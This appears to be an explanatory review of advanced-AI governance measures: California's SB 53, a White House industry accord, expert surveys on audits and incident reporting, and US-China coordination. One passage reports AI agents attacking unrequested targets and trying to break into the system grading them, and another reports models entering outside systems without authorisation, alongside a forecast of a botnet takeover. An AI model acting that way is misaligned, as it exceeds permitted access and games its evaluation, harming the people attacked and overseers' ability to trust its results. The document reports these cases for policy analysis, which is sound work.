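# Priority governance measures for advanced AI: international coordination, cooperation between developers, and the alternatives

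## The problem and the measures on offer

Advanced AI governance consists of the laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements that shape how people build and use the most capable AI systems. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers research that clarifies the problem, research on who could act and by what means, and arguments for particular policies. According to the review, researchers' priorities depend on how they see the danger and on which options seem open to governments and companies.

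### What advanced AI means and who builds it

"Advanced AI" has no generally accepted definition. The review lists a dozen related terms, including artificial general intelligence, highly capable foundation models and superintelligence. In arguments over priorities, the phrase usually covers general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and the stronger systems that may follow. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In White House texts since then, "super intelligence" can mean AI of any kind, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people.

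A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that highest level. American frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them. Nvidia matters to the debate mainly because it designs the chips most of them rely on.

Laws need a more precise threshold than "near the highest level", and California's legislators based theirs on compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. The state's SB 53, an act of September 2025 whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with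 yearly revenue above $500 million. A compute threshold is practical because a company can usually work out before training starts whether the rule will apply. But compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and the legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller models from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that help determine how it turns inputs into outputs. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. This matters for governance because a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but cannot recall copies that other people already hold.

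### The harms that the proposals address

More than 100 experts contributed to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the report sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Most of the measures proposed as the top priority address a narrower set of risks.

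The most familiar danger is misuse, in which someone with hostile aims uses a model to help break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. SB 53 covers both dangers and sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

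Concern about loss of control long rested on theoretical argument, but some small-scale cases occurred in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's forecast, but the pattern behind it extends beyond OpenAI. Mascellino also noted four cases in which Anthropic's models got into outside systems without authorisation, and a testing incident at Meta.

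Concentration of power is the hardest of these dangers to write into a rule. The fear is that whoever controls the most capable systems could gain lasting power over rivals or citizens. Fortune (2026) listed concentrated power and wealth among Amodei's long-standing warnings, and Semafor's summary of an Amodei essay mentioned autocratic states that use AI for repression. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits this danger. Measures against the other two dangers can also make this one worse. Restricting open-weight models may keep dangerous abilities from criminals while leaving those abilities in fewer hands, and an international body strong enough to enforce a limit on training would itself hold unusual power.

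### The coordination problem

Suppose two companies each have a new model nearly ready, and each would prefer that they both spend six more months on testing. If only one waits, its rival takes the customers and the investment, and the public is hardly safer because the rival's less tested model is already in use. Both companies can foresee this, so if each doubts that the other will wait, both release early, even if neither is reckless. Governments can face the same problem with more at stake, because a country that restrains its own developers may fear that a rival power will gain a military or economic lead.

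*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed in July, describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown in automated AI research, in case the world needs one, but not to impose a slowdown. The statement is good evidence that insiders feel competitive pressure. It does not show whether that pressure has made their products less safe, a question researchers have studied with formal models of races.

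Competition may also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers and so force rivals to copy them. Amodei reports asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and says those companies then became much more interested in those practices. Amodei is an interested party, and grants in the same passage that commercial competition driving standards down is "very real".

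The parties have a coordination problem in the strict sense only if they would all rather everyone proceed carefully than everyone rush. In that case, each party needs reason to believe that the others are also holding back, so verification (checking that parties keep an agreement) matters a great deal. If one party wants to go fast whatever the others do, such assurance will not help, and only persuasion or compulsion could change the outcome. Much of the dispute over the United States and China is about which of these situations the two governments are in.

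### Who would have to act

The proposed measures are easier to compare when sorted by who has to act, because that largely determines how many others must agree and what happens if someone fails to comply.

A single developer can test its models before release, protect their weights from theft, and hold a model back without anyone's permission. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to the company similar to an employee's. Amodei's essay describes their job as checking that the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess training processes as well as finished models. It cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. This public commitment remains voluntary, carries no legal penalty if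 broken, and gives outsiders no information about companies that have not made one.

Developers acting together can share safety standards or agree on a pace. The clearest example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump. By Mascellino's account it calls for four layers of protection at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

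- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they uncover.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the accord, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. These measures concern oversight. Agreeing on a pace would require more of the same companies, because each would have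 to slow down somewhat, and Amodei concedes that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult without government support.

A single government can regulate the developers within its jurisdiction. It can require third-party audits, in which people independent of a company examine its models or safety practices. It can require companies to get a licence before they train or release a model, and it can hold them liable for the harm their models do. California's SB 53 is milder, requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to follow it. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

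The bill's passage shows what a single legislature may have to give up to pass any law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill, which followed Governor Newsom's veto of a broader one, as a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. To meet objections, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Incidents like the OpenAI-Hugging Face attacks, which injured no one, would apparently be reportable only if a model deceived its developer to escape controls or monitoring and materially raised the risk of catastrophe by doing so.

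Governments can jointly set up channels for reporting incidents, agree on limits to training, or create an international agency to inspect and enforce. The two leading AI powers have so far only committed to the first of these, which is the most modest. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records that during President Xi's visit in September the two countries agreed to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The three-sentence item does not define an incident, oblige either side to report one, or restrict what either country's developers may train.

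A measure can move from one of these levels to another. Outside scrutiny began as a promise by one company, Anthropic, and appeared in looser form in the accord weeks later. By November it was among Amodei's five proposed principles for national legislation, which also include limits on how fast AI systems can help build their successors. The inspectors might do the same work at each level, but the level determines who can refuse them entry.

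### What "priority" can mean

People who call a measure a priority may mean that it would reduce the danger most if the right parties adopted it, or that it is the most feasible under present laws and governments. They may also mean that it is the most neglected, so that an extra year of work or million dollars would achieve more there than elsewhere.

A hypothetical example shows how far these meanings can diverge. A treaty limiting training would remove half of some risk but has a 2% chance of adoption, while a system of incident reporting would remove a twentieth of the risk and has a 60% chance. The treaty would be ten times as effective if adopted, but incident reporting offers the larger expected reduction, 3% of the risk against 1%. If a campaign could raise the treaty's chances to 10%, and the same effort would raise those of incident reporting only to 70%, the treaty campaign would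 gain 4 percentage points of risk reduction and the reporting campaign half a point. A funder might then sensibly back the measure less likely to succeed. Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, but the example explains how two experts can agree on every fact and still rank the measures differently, and why surveys that ask about effectiveness will not produce the same list as surveys that ask about feasibility.

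Neglect is the hardest of the three to judge, partly because it changes quickly. *Advanced AI Governance* found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world still lacked the tools to pace development deliberately. Many people can be debating a problem while few work on practical questions, such as how an inspector would check a data centre.

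### Four positions

The main positions differ over which measures should come first, and one person can hold parts of several. Amodei, for example, favours national legislation, an agreed pace of development, talks with China and continued controls on exports to China. He rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable.

Supporters of a binding international limit want states to be legally obliged to stop training or research beyond a set point until stated conditions are met. They believe that only such obligations between states can remove the pressure to race. Supporters of an agreed pace want frontier developers to continue development but slow the growth of capabilities together, with governments providing legal backing and checks. Those who put national rules first want each government to regulate the developers already under its jurisdiction, without waiting for rival countries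 to do the same. Those who give coordination low priority think that the dangers are overstated, that keeping a lead over rivals matters more, or that effort spent on agreements would do more good elsewhere.

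## Which measures experts rate as effective, and which as feasible

AI governance experts rate outside audits, risk assessments before release and incident reporting near the top in surveys about what developers should do or what would reduce risk. A panel in the United States that also considered what was feasible there put mandatory audits near the bottom. These results conflict less than they seem to, because different people were answering different questions.

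### What developers should do: the 2023 survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey of 51 experts, out of 92 invited, who responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half worked at AI companies, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and nonprofit organisations. The paper concerns "AGI labs", companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta in this group.

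Respondents read up to 50 statements about what these companies should do and scored each from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed with almost all of the statements, with average support of 85.2% and a mean score of 1.39. Support was 98% (all but one of the 51 respondents) for several practices, including assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning third-party audits of models, restricting how people may use powerful models, and hiring external red teams, who attack a model to find its faults.

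Because agreement is so broad, the statements' ranking is more informative than the percentages. The table lists the statements about other companies, governments or the pace of development alongside two of the most popular.

| What the companies should do | Mean score | Rank out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 1.9 | 1 |
| Commission third-party audits before deployment | 1.8 | 3 |
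| Report accidents and near misses to state authorities and other labs | 1.7 | 10 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 | 16 |
| Share threat intelligence and news of security incidents with other labs | 1.5 | 20 |
| Increase the compute of the largest training runs only gradually | 1.2 | 41 |
| Register large training runs with a state authority | 1.1 | 43 |
| Notify a state authority before deployment | 0.9 | 46 |
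| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 0.7 | 48 |
| Avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 | 49 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.4 | 50 |

The three lowest-scoring statements all tie a company's releases to its rivals. Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support. About 42% of respondents agreed with it, 29% neither agreed nor disagreed, 16% did not know and only 13% disagreed. No respondent disagreed that companies should share security information with one another, so the experts were not against cooperation itself.

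The difference may exist because news of an attack helps rivals protect themselves, whereas advance notice of a launch gives them commercial information. This is a guess, since the survey did not ask for reasons. Participants at a workshop held while the survey was open named several obstacles to good practice in general, including antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, and the fear that a less responsible developer would develop advanced AI first. Either could make notifying a rival seem unwise or impractical.

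Respondents from the companies were more open to scrutiny by rivals (1.2) than those from universities (0.3) or civil society (0.2). But the groups had only 25, 13 and 13 people, and no difference between sectors on any single statement was statistically significant.

The scores also bear on pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast capabilities advance. Respondents clearly favoured a pause when tests reveal a dangerous capability. They were much less supportive of a standing rule against releasing models far ahead of the rest, which drew more disagreement (16.2%) than any other statement. A company can commit to the pause by looking only at its own model, but to follow the standing rule it has to track its rivals' releases and may have to hold back a product that has passed every test.

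The survey dates from spring 2023, when OpenAI had announced plans to commission third-party audits. The survey paper reports finding no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. By September 2026 Google and Anthropic had both accepted outside auditors or evaluators by signing the White House accord. The survey's most useful finding at the time was support for the principle of outside scrutiny, but it now does little to resolve the disputes, which are about who picks the auditors, what they may see and whether the law should require them.

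### Effectiveness when the law is taken for granted

A 2024 survey of 76 experts addressed effectiveness more directly. The experts considered 27 measures against systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to society, from general-purpose AI models. The measures included technical methods, such as making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, as well as customer identity checks, staged release and registration of large training runs. Respondents had to assume that each measure was required by law and carried out well.

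The experts rated incident reporting, third-party audits before deployment and risk assessments before deployment highest. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 86% of respondents agreed that risk assessments would be effective, and between 62% and 87% agreed that audits would be. The experts also considered a wide range of the measures technically feasible, meaning that engineers and assessors could do the work, not that any legislature would require it.

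The ratings assume that audits are legally required and well run. This assumption is useful because, without it, a low rating could mean either that a respondent thinks audits find little or that they expect companies to lobby against them. But it also rules out many of the ways an audit can fail. An auditor may depend on the company for future work or see only the finished model, and managers may ignore the findings. The ratings therefore describe audits at their best, and support for the audits a real law would produce could be considerably lower.

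### What a US panel thought feasible

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) took politics into account. The study, for the American research organisation RAND, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy completed three rounds. They assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might push developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, such as a major cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of human control.

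The panel was not optimistic about any category of measure, and judged most to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. Panellists thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

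Romanosky and colleagues concluded that policymakers may do best to concentrate on the more promising measures that need no federal involvement, particularly well-structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they look for faults in good faith. The 2023 workshop had noted that developers also have a legal reason to avoid disclosure, since a developer that records and discloses a risk may be creating evidence for a later lawsuit against itself. Efforts to increase disclosure, whether voluntary or compulsory, have to address that deterrent.

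By the last round, the panellists had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. Seeing one another's doubts may have influenced them, as may the change of US president during the two-month study. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI the same day.

### Why audits rank so differently

Respondents to the 2024 survey were asked to assume that a law requiring audits was already in place, but the passage of such a law was one of the things RAND's American panel doubted most. An expert who thought compulsory audits valuable but unlikely to pass Congress could therefore truthfully rate them near the top in the 2024 survey and near the bottom in RAND's.

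The two studies also rated different things. The 2024 survey covered audits, while RAND's category was mandatory audits as a way of changing developers' incentives. An expert could consistently want companies to open their models to outsiders and doubt that a law is the best way to achieve this. The 2023 statement is compatible with either view, because it says only that labs should "commission" audits.

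Political feasibility cannot explain the whole gap, because RAND's panel also doubted whether most of the measures were desirable. A measure can be effective against the risk it targets and still have drawbacks that make it undesirable. There are plausible reasons to hesitate over mandatory audits in particular. Participants in the 2023 workshop noted that the field lacked agreed criteria for evaluating models and that the technology was changing quickly. If a law fixes an auditing method before good ones exist, companies may focus on passing a poor test. Supporters of mandates can reply that auditors will develop better methods only once demand for audits is steady, and that the companies least willing to volunteer may be the ones that most need checking. None of these surveys tests either argument.

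Disclosure has more expert support as both effective and feasible than any other measure on these lists. Incident reporting was among the strongest measures in the 2024 survey and ranked tenth of 50 in 2023, and RAND's panel put incentives to find and disclose risks among its top two measures. These measures work differently, since incentives reward companies or researchers for coming forward, while a reporting duty penalises them for staying silent.

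Later events fit the RAND panel's expectations fairly well. California's SB 53, passed seven months after the panel finished, relies on disclosure because its audit requirement was dropped before passage. The White House accord includes outside auditors only as a voluntary promise. In both cases, the politically feasible measure was weaker than the one experts had rated highly for its effects.

Even so, judgements of feasibility go out of date quickly. The panel answered before any American state had a law like SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) now describes California's choices in implementing that law as important for AI governance across the country and abroad. A serious accident or a new government could again change what is feasible within months. Views about what an audit can detect should change more slowly, because they depend on the methods available to auditors.

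### What a European panel wanted and what it expected

In Europe, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked about desirability and probability separately, which made the gap between them visible. They ran a Policy Delphi, a version of the method meant to bring out policy disagreements instead of producing a consensus. Of the 203 experts they invited in April 2024, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Most worked in universities, think tanks or the EU institutions. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and only one answered the second.

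In the first round, respondents rated how likely and how desirable various possible futures were. Of the respondents, 48% thought it desirable that safety concerns should lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years, but only 9% thought it likely. Strong global treaties or governing bodies by the end of the decade seemed desirable to 86% and likely to 28%. Four in five expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation, and nearly all of them considered this undesirable.

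In the second round, 80 per cent of respondents disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One respondent argued that competition made self-regulation "wholly unsuitable" and cited companies in the United Kingdom that had promised early access for testing and then failed to provide it. RAND's panel, by contrast, had placed voluntary standards among its two most promising options.

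The setting explains much of this difference. European respondents were saying what EU policy should be based on, and the EU already had its AI Act, which imposes binding duties on AI companies. The American respondents were comparing options while expecting no comprehensive federal law for years. A voluntary standard may therefore be the best measure available in the US, even if it would be a step backwards in the EU. Almost none of the European respondents came from industry, which probably also raised their figure.

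Already having a law also changed what the Europeans thought urgent. When asked what would keep the AI Act useful as the technology changed, 84% said it was important that the authorities enforcing it have enough resources, the highest figure for any of the six options. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. In effect, the respondents rejected the assumption, built into the 2024 effectiveness survey, that measures would be carried out well.

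### Agreement fades as the details are filled in

A rule about advanced AI needs a threshold that determines which models or companies it covers. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts between August and October 2024, alongside a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set the thresholds together, and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. They were divided over how many thresholds there should be, how to set them, and what role training compute should play.

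The last of these divisions matters because SB 53 relies on a compute threshold. An expert can support audits of dangerous models and still think that a compute threshold picks out the wrong ones. The Europeans showed a similar pattern. They gave infrastructure and computing power the highest total score when rating five stages in the life of an AI system as priorities for EU regulation, but only 58% agreed that the EU should proactively regulate infrastructure, computing power and chips rather than focus only on how people use AI. That fell short of the 60% the researchers required for even a low level of consensus.

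The same effect probably explains part of the near-unanimity in the 2023 survey. The survey paper suggests that abstract wording may have raised agreement. The statements also didn't specify when companies should adopt each practice, so a respondent who wanted audits immediately and another who wanted them only for much more powerful systems could both strongly agree. For someone drafting a law, the 98% agreement shows that few of these experts would object to the idea, but passing the law would depend on agreement about its specific clauses.

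### Limits of the evidence

All of these studies measure what experts believe. None compares companies that had audits with companies that did not, or counts the accidents a reporting scheme prevented. Such evidence barely exists for the gravest dangers, because those catastrophes have not happened, so informed opinion may be the best guide available. But agreement among 50 people who read the same papers and attend the same workshops is much weaker evidence than 50 independent observations.

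The way the experts were selected makes this worse. The 2023 survey chose them partly by their publications and positions, and acknowledges a likely bias towards people the research team knew. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, later had two evaluators examine the paper. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) raises the possibility that safety-minded respondents were over-represented, and warns against treating abstract agreement as a sign of what would happen in practice. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) records that both evaluators nonetheless rated the work highly, and discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

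The criticism affects some results more than others. People who already worry about catastrophic risk are likely to approve of most safety practices, so the high average score is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The low scores for notifying and scrutinising rivals are harder to explain this way, because one might expect a safety-minded panel to favour these practices.

Small panels also make percentages look more exact than they are. Each person in the second European round accounted for about five percentage points, so a result could have moved from one of the study's consensus categories to another if three people had changed their minds. RAND's panel was only slightly larger, so its broad ordering, with disclosure well ahead of mandates, deserves more weight than the position of any category in the middle.

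The form of a question can also change the answer. Several European respondents stressed in written comments that citizens should take part in governing AI. But when the same panel ranked a set of priorities, citizen participation came last, behind measures such as safety evaluations of advanced models and the regulation of computing power. The 2023 survey didn't require a ranking, so respondents could agree with any number of the 50 practices. A legislature with time for one bill, or a company with a fixed safety budget, faces a decision more like the ranking.

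The most serious limitation of these surveys for setting priorities is that they did not ask about options such as a treaty or an agreed pace of development. Nearly all of the 50 statements in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, and most of the measures in the 2024 survey, describe something a single developer could do on its own. The high ranking of audits and risk assessments therefore shows that experts prefer them to other measures of this kind, but not whether they would prefer them to the omitted options. Yet experts regard competition as a major source of danger. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, who placed competitive dynamics among the five risks, out of 24, with the most severe expected harms over the next five years.

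Some respondents in 2023 noticed the gap when asked which practices were missing. Two proposed merge-and-assist clauses, in which a company promises to stop competing with and start helping a rival that is close to building AGI. Only one other suggestion came from more than one person. Another respondent wanted companies to tell each other how much computing hardware they had and what they planned to train, so that none would speed up because of a mistaken belief about the others.

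## Where experts place coordination between governments and between developers

Experts generally want more coordination on advanced AI than they expect to see. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 covered topics that the studies of audits and incident reporting had mostly left out, including relations between China and the United States, the dangers of competition, and prospects for common international rules. But the researchers asked different groups different questions. Some asked what people wanted and others asked what they expected, so a forecast that countries will fail to agree should not be read as opposition to an agreement.

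### Where AI safety leaders would put more effort

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders of the field concerned with risks to humanity's survival. Before the 2026 summit, its organisers surveyed attendees about risks and priorities, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. In one question, respondents chose up to three of 14 fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The top group was advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (pressing companies to change their behaviour) and China-US relations. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by about nine of the 58 people who answered (15%).

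The question was about where additional resources should go, so a field could rank highly because it was neglected. One respondent wrote that their answers to a related question mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. China-US relations could therefore reach the top group even if most respondents thought an agreement was unlikely.

Another respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium, and would have given it "much more" effort. This person conceded that it would be "a heavy lift" but thought the alternatives looked fragile.

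Of the 59 respondents, 43 also wanted more or much more effort to address the danger that people would use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents as a whole leaned slightly against more effort to prevent a takeover by AI systems themselves, mainly because of those who expected human-level AI after 2032. Respondents who fear a human seizure of power may be warier of giving one international body control over AI training.

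Critics questioned how well the attendees represented the field. One estimated that their circle accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. This critic also complained that the organisers had recommended memos promoting work on human takeover before polling people on that topic. An organiser accepted that the event drew on a particular community but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

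The complaint about the memos mostly concerns the result on human takeover. The narrow range of attendees matters more for the ranking of China-US relations, but it is hard to say whether it would have raised or lowered that ranking. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that the summit might have under-represented. They included campaigners for a pause, who would presumably have ranked international agreement higher, and people around Anthropic, whom the commenter considered more favourable to racing. One attendee thought about half of the five had been reasonably well represented.

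*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank, cites the survey in arguing that extra effort does more good through advocacy than research. It counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. It also cites a tentative estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the risk of an AI takeover was about 45% under roughly today's conditions and about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction.

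These figures bear on how neglected advocacy is and how much an agreement would help. The essay's conclusion also depends on how much the chance of an agreement would rise with more advocacy. In one campaigning study it cites, ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 of a standard deviation. The writer infers that advocates need to reach policymakers repeatedly and through several independent voices. The writer declares an interest, since their think tank does this kind of work.

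An earlier survey, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, was designed to connect such choices to an overall plan. It went to 229 people in October and November 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and 107 responded. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, meaning aims more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a single project. It also asked for each respondent's "theory of victory", the main plan for how humanity might manage the arrival of transformative AI and secure good long-term outcomes. Someone whose plan depends on an international agreement has a different reason to fund diplomacy from someone who sees diplomacy as one useful project among many. Rethink Priorities restricted how readers may share the results, so in public debate the survey is useful mainly as a model for later ones.

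### Competition as a danger, and who should deal with it

Concern about competition extends well beyond the summit's participants. The 272 experts in the Delphi study of late 2025 ranked "competitive dynamics", a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. The panel gave it a mean severity score of 3.49 out of 5, the same score as dangerous AI capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

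On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as they were. The study defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to institutions. The experts' estimate fell to about 7% if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by a similar number of points, from 21.5% to 12%, which was a smaller proportional fall.

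This may mean that the experts consider a race easier to moderate than other grave dangers. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher starting estimates have more room to fall, but competitive dynamics started lower, so this doesn't explain the difference between these two. More importantly, the study didn't specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined a treaty, another a national auditing law and a third a set of industry standards. The result therefore gives some reason to think a remedy exists, but no reason to prefer coordination over other remedies.

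The experts' concern about competition also depended on how the study asked about it. Respondents rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise. When all of them could choose three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Many experts may see a race as a cause of other harms, so someone worried that competition will lead to a cyberattack might choose the cyberattack.

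The experts held two groups chiefly responsible for dealing with the risks: developers of general-purpose AI, and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations). Both received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers is not enough because of competitive pressure. They add that some risks, including competitive dynamics, may need international coordination because most legislation applies only within one country.

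That argument is a plausible reading of the ratings, but the panel did not vote on it. The panellists were not asked which remedies would work, and the study's category of governance bodies combined national and international institutions, so someone who favours national rules first could accept every rating.

AI researchers who see a severe risk may still disagree about shared limits. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the interviewees were split over whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that, if crossed, should prompt a major response from developers or governments. Almost all of them supported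 measures to increase transparency.

The 2023 survey of good practice at AI companies found a similar pattern, with strong support for sharing security information and much weaker support for notifying rivals before a release. A shared red line may require a company to stop, whereas transparency lets outsiders see what it is doing. The interviews suggest that stopping would be hard. One startup founder said holding a model back is expensive because companies have to show investors growing revenue.

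Even transparency may be hard to achieve. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A common explanation was that companies would not want to speed up their competitors' research by releasing them. A developer that had promised to keep pace with others could not then judge their progress from the products on sale.

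Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, so their interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. The employees' statement of July 2026, which asked for tools to slow automated AI research if necessary, had far more signatories. But it includes only people willing to sign, and it cannot show whether opinion inside the companies has changed since the interviews.

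### What national security practitioners would rule out

Current and former officials are closer to the decisions that a US-China agreement would involve. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience, and the group included retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council.

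The experts agreed most strongly about nuclear weapons. Almost all (96%) said a human must make any decision to use them, and 89% said AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications. Smaller majorities supported bans on autonomous military action (70%), autonomous cyber operations (67%) and lethal force without human authorisation (56%).

A government can adopt most of these limits without anyone else's consent. The United States could keep humans in charge of its own nuclear launches whether or not China did the same, although a matching promise would make both countries safer. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, however, require cooperation. They help rivals avoid misreading one another without necessarily limiting their weapons. In the online summary of the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future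 of National Security*, 72% of respondents to the nuclear section supported such measures for AI, 62% backed red lines on specific uses, and 59% backed using AI to help verify treaties. Only people with relevant expertise answered that section, so these percentages are based on fewer than 111 people.

People who support nuclear safeguards do not necessarily support limits on training AI models. A practitioner may want a hotline with Beijing because they expect both countries to keep developing military AI at full speed. In written answers, respondents disagreed about whether to "race or restrain", as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put it. Some stressed winning the competition, while others would have moved resources into arms control even if this somewhat weakened American capabilities. A majority (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, but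 either camp could cite that risk to support its position.

Many respondents were still uneasy about the present course. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75%. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe and a level they would accept, 61% put the risk at or above that level. Yet Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found little confidence that institutions were ready to deliver the safeguards respondents wanted.

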